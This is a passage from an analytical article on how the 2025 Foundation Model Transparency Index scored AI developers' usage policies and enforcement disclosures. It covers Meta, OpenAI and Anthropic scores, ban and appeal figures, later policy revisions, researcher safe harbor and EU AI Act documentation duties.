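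Meta's score suggests that the scorers read the notes this way. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company's whole answer is two links, to the licence and the use policy for its open-weight model Llama 4. The scorers' justification is "AUP describes many prohibited uses", which covers only one category. Meta's answer also didn't confirm which channels the policy covers. The licence contains something close to a restricted use, since companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for permission. However, the scorers cited that clause under permitted users.

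OpenAI's answer barely mentions uses. The company copied its answer to the permitted-users indicator, which covers the minimum age, sanctioned countries and people who violate the usage policies. The scorers still awarded the point, explaining that "Usage policy suffices", although Wan and colleagues had urged companies to write self-contained answers and not simply point to existing documents.

So the uses indicator did not become harder to satisfy, and Meta's score suggests that it became slightly easier. The term "restricted", which had meant subject to extra scrutiny, also became looser. The index team's 2025 sample answer uses the example of violent or sexual content to which a developer applies "additional filters". A filter limits what the model produces, so the example confuses usage policy with model behavior policy.

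Under the notes, a developer also earns the point "if there are no restrictions on users". The same sentence appears under the permitted-users indicator, and someone probably copied it from there without changing "users" to "uses". With that correction, the rule would formalize how Microsoft's Phi-2 was scored in 2024, when it got full marks with no rules on use.

### Enforcement figures replace reasons and appeals

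The index no longer scores developers on whether they explain enforcement actions to the affected users or allow appeals. It still has an indicator on enforcement, now called "AUP enforcement process", which covers how the developer detects, reviews and responds to violations. Two indicators are new to the group: "AUP enforcement frequency", which covers statistics such as the number of violations or bans, and "Regional policy variations", which covers whether the usage policy or model behavior policy differs by region.

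Wan and colleagues took the idea for these indicators from social media platforms, which publish figures on how they enforce their rules. Their example is Meta's enforcement report for its platforms.

Statistics fill a gap in the earlier editions, where a developer could get full marks for describing an enforcement process that it never used. But they do little to help a customer who has just lost an account and wants to know why. If a developer has since removed the information about reasons or appeals that it disclosed in 2024, the removal will not have affected its score on usage policy.

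Oddly, the revised test still gives a developer the points for enforcement process and frequency if it openly says it does not enforce its policy. Meta left both answers blank and got zero, but it could have earned both points by stating that it does not police people who download Llama 4, if that is the case.

### Every developer passed on uses

The 13 developers together earned 45 of a possible 65 points on usage policy, an average of 69%. All 13 earned the indicators on uses and permitted users, which account for 26 of those points. They earned 19 of 39 points on the other three indicators.

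Anthropic was the only developer to get all five points. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got four each. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got three, and Meta got two. The table shows how three of these developers got their scores. Anthropic's answers come from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

| Indicator | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Meta (Llama 4) |
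|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted users | 1: age limit and supported countries | 1: age limit and sanctions | 1: limits on very large companies and on EU users |
| Uses | 1: policy has restricted and prohibited uses | 1: policy suffices | 1: policy has many prohibited uses |
| Enforcement process | 1: monitoring, then limits, suspension or termination | 0: one line about image generation | 0: no answer |
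| Enforcement frequency | 1: bans, appeals and reversals | 0: no answer | 0: no answer |
| Regional variations | 1: no differences | 1: no differences | 0: no answer |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Anthropic objected to the regional indicator much as EleutherAI had earlier objected to making developers disclaim things. It wrote in its entry that its policy does not differ by region and that "we should not need to say that explicitly", since readers would assume it. Anthropic got the point for the indicator, having stated this in its entry.

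Meta got a zero for regional variations because, the scorers wrote, it did not disclose the information. Yet under permitted users they had noted that Meta's policy bars people in the EU from using its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. That is a regional difference, so the stated reason is not quite right. The zero is still defensible, because the notes call for examples from several regions.

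Usage policy was one of the easier parts of the index. The mean score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 to 41. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 points each, and each earned three of those points for usage policy. IBM scored a record 95 but missed one of the five usage-policy points. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosure is high where it matches what regulators expect and what companies normally publish with a product release.

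The way the index gathered its information supports this. The index team contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports. The team wrote the other six reports itself, including Anthropic's. Stanford CRFM lists who prepared each report. Across the whole index, the team's reports scored about half as much as the companies' own. On usage policy, the team's reports averaged 67% and the companies' averaged 71%, presumably because anyone can find a usage policy online without the company's help.

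Developers of open-weight models averaged 64% and other developers 73%, a smaller gap than in 2023. Dropping the questions about reasons and appeals may have helped narrow the gap, but the companies in each group have also changed.

### OpenAI's shrinking account of enforcement

In 2024, OpenAI earned the enforcement point with a passage from GPT-4's system card, a document that describes the model's risks and safeguards. According to the passage, OpenAI used human reviewers and automated classifiers to find content that might violate its policies. It could warn users who repeatedly broke the rules, suspend them temporarily or, in severe cases, ban them. Reviewers also checked that the classifiers were blocking the right content, and the company investigated unusual API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

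For o3, OpenAI answered with a single line from the new system card: the model can refuse to use the image generation tool if a prompt may violate OpenAI's policies. The scorers called this "No substantive response". A refusal blocks only one image, and customers can't tell from this line whether they could lose their accounts for trying again.

OpenAI's enforcement probably did not shrink. The company has said that it relies on both automated systems and human reviewers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. OpenAI's report to the index also mentions classifiers for detecting violations, in its answer about documentation for responsible use. The company wrote that report and could respond to the initial scores, so it could have described the process again with very little effort. Anthropic earned the same point with a fairly general statement that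 its safety team monitors use and may throttle, suspend or terminate access.

The lost point is stronger evidence that OpenAI took little care over its answer than that it changed how it treats violators. It still matters to customers, who would now have to piece together the enforcement process from several documents.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic earned the frequency point by reporting that it banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025, and that users filed 35,000 appeals and won about 1,000 of them (Anthropic, 2025). The index's sample answer describes a more detailed quarterly report that counts violations by type of prohibited use, but any enforcement statistics qualify under the notes.

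The numbers have since risen sharply. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. For January to June 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals.

Anthropic's two ban totals may cover different kinds of violations, so the sixteenfold increase in a year does not show that misuse rose as much. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, the description also covered violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy. The later total could therefore include someone who opened an account from an unsupported country but never asked Claude for anything prohibited.

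About 3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in the first half of 2025, and about 11% a year later. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or reviewed appeals more generously. Most banned users never appealed (the 2026 appeals equal about 3.5% of the bans), so the number of wrongful bans could be well above 42,000. The index no longer gives credit for disclosing an appeals process, but these figures are among the most useful that its new indicator has drawn attention to.

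OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* (2026) also says that the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases between January and June 2026. These reports cover only one of many prohibited uses, but the index's notes are loose enough that the count might earn the frequency point.

### Policies rewritten after the scoring

In July 2026, the index website that Bommasani and colleagues maintain still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. No edition has yet scored the Anthropic and OpenAI policies that took effect eight days apart in November 2026.

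Anthropic's new version took effect on November 12. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes the policy's main requirement for businesses. A qualified person must review AI-generated recommendations in fields such as medical diagnosis, legal advice, credit, hiring, insurance and housing before the business delivers them, and the business must disclose that it used AI. Anthropic took the same approach to professional advice in 2023. The rule is clearer than a general ban on harmful advice because a company screening job applicants can see that the rule applies to it, though the company would still have to work out who counts as qualified.

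The new version also forbids using Claude's outputs to train other models without Anthropic's prior authorisation. Because Anthropic can permit this, it is a restricted use as the index originally defined the term.

The version it replaced had been in force since September 15, 2025. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* notes that this version applied to people who reached Claude through authorised resellers and third-party apps as well as to direct customers. On paper, then, a cloud company's customers had to follow Anthropic's rules when using Claude, but that didn't settle who would check that they did, the weakness Klyman had found in 2024.

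The policy that the index team quoted in Anthropic's 2025 report allows the company to use contracts to tailor its use restrictions to the "public mission and legal authorities" of certain government customers, provided it first judges that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms. Readers of the public rules on weapons or surveillance therefore can't tell whether a particular agency has negotiated different ones.

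OpenAI handles this through the approval requirements in its November 2026 update. It had already acted on its earlier national security rules. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI flagged accounts linked to the Chinese government that had asked ChatGPT to propose large systems for monitoring social media conversations. An approval rule is more flexible than a ban, but outsiders can judge it only if they learn which uses OpenAI approves. For another indicator in the 2025 index, developers were asked to name their five largest government contracts, and OpenAI did not answer.

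### Protection for researchers

The 2025 edition also added a question about safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against outsiders, such as red teamers, who test a model in good faith. According to the notes, the promise should cover flaws in the AI as well as ordinary software vulnerabilities, but a developer that clearly states it has no such policy also gets the point.

OpenAI earned the point with the safe harbor in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws. But many safety researchers study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and the programme excludes them. The scorers noted that protection for research on model issues "remains unclear" but still gave OpenAI the point. The score is therefore weak evidence that a researcher would be protected when testing whether o3 would help with a prohibited task.

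### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act now requires many developers to document their acceptable-use policies. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for roughly what the index calls foundation models. They must include the policies that apply to a model in a technical file, which they must give the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and in documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

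These obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, and penalties followed a year later. Neither set of documents has to be public. Wan and colleagues observe that the Act requires little public transparency from model developers, though its accompanying code of practice encourages them to consider publishing what they document. Bommasani, who helps lead the index, helped write the code.

Seven of the 13 scored companies had fully signed the code by the 2025 edition, and xAI had signed part of it. Those eight averaged 75% on usage policy, compared with 60% for the five that had not signed, including Meta. The code is unlikely to be the cause, because it appeared midway through the scoring and Wan and colleagues doubt that it affected how much companies disclosed. The Act's documentation lists also cover only the policies, so a developer can meet the documentation duty without counting bans.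 Most of the 13 companies still had points to gain on enforcement.
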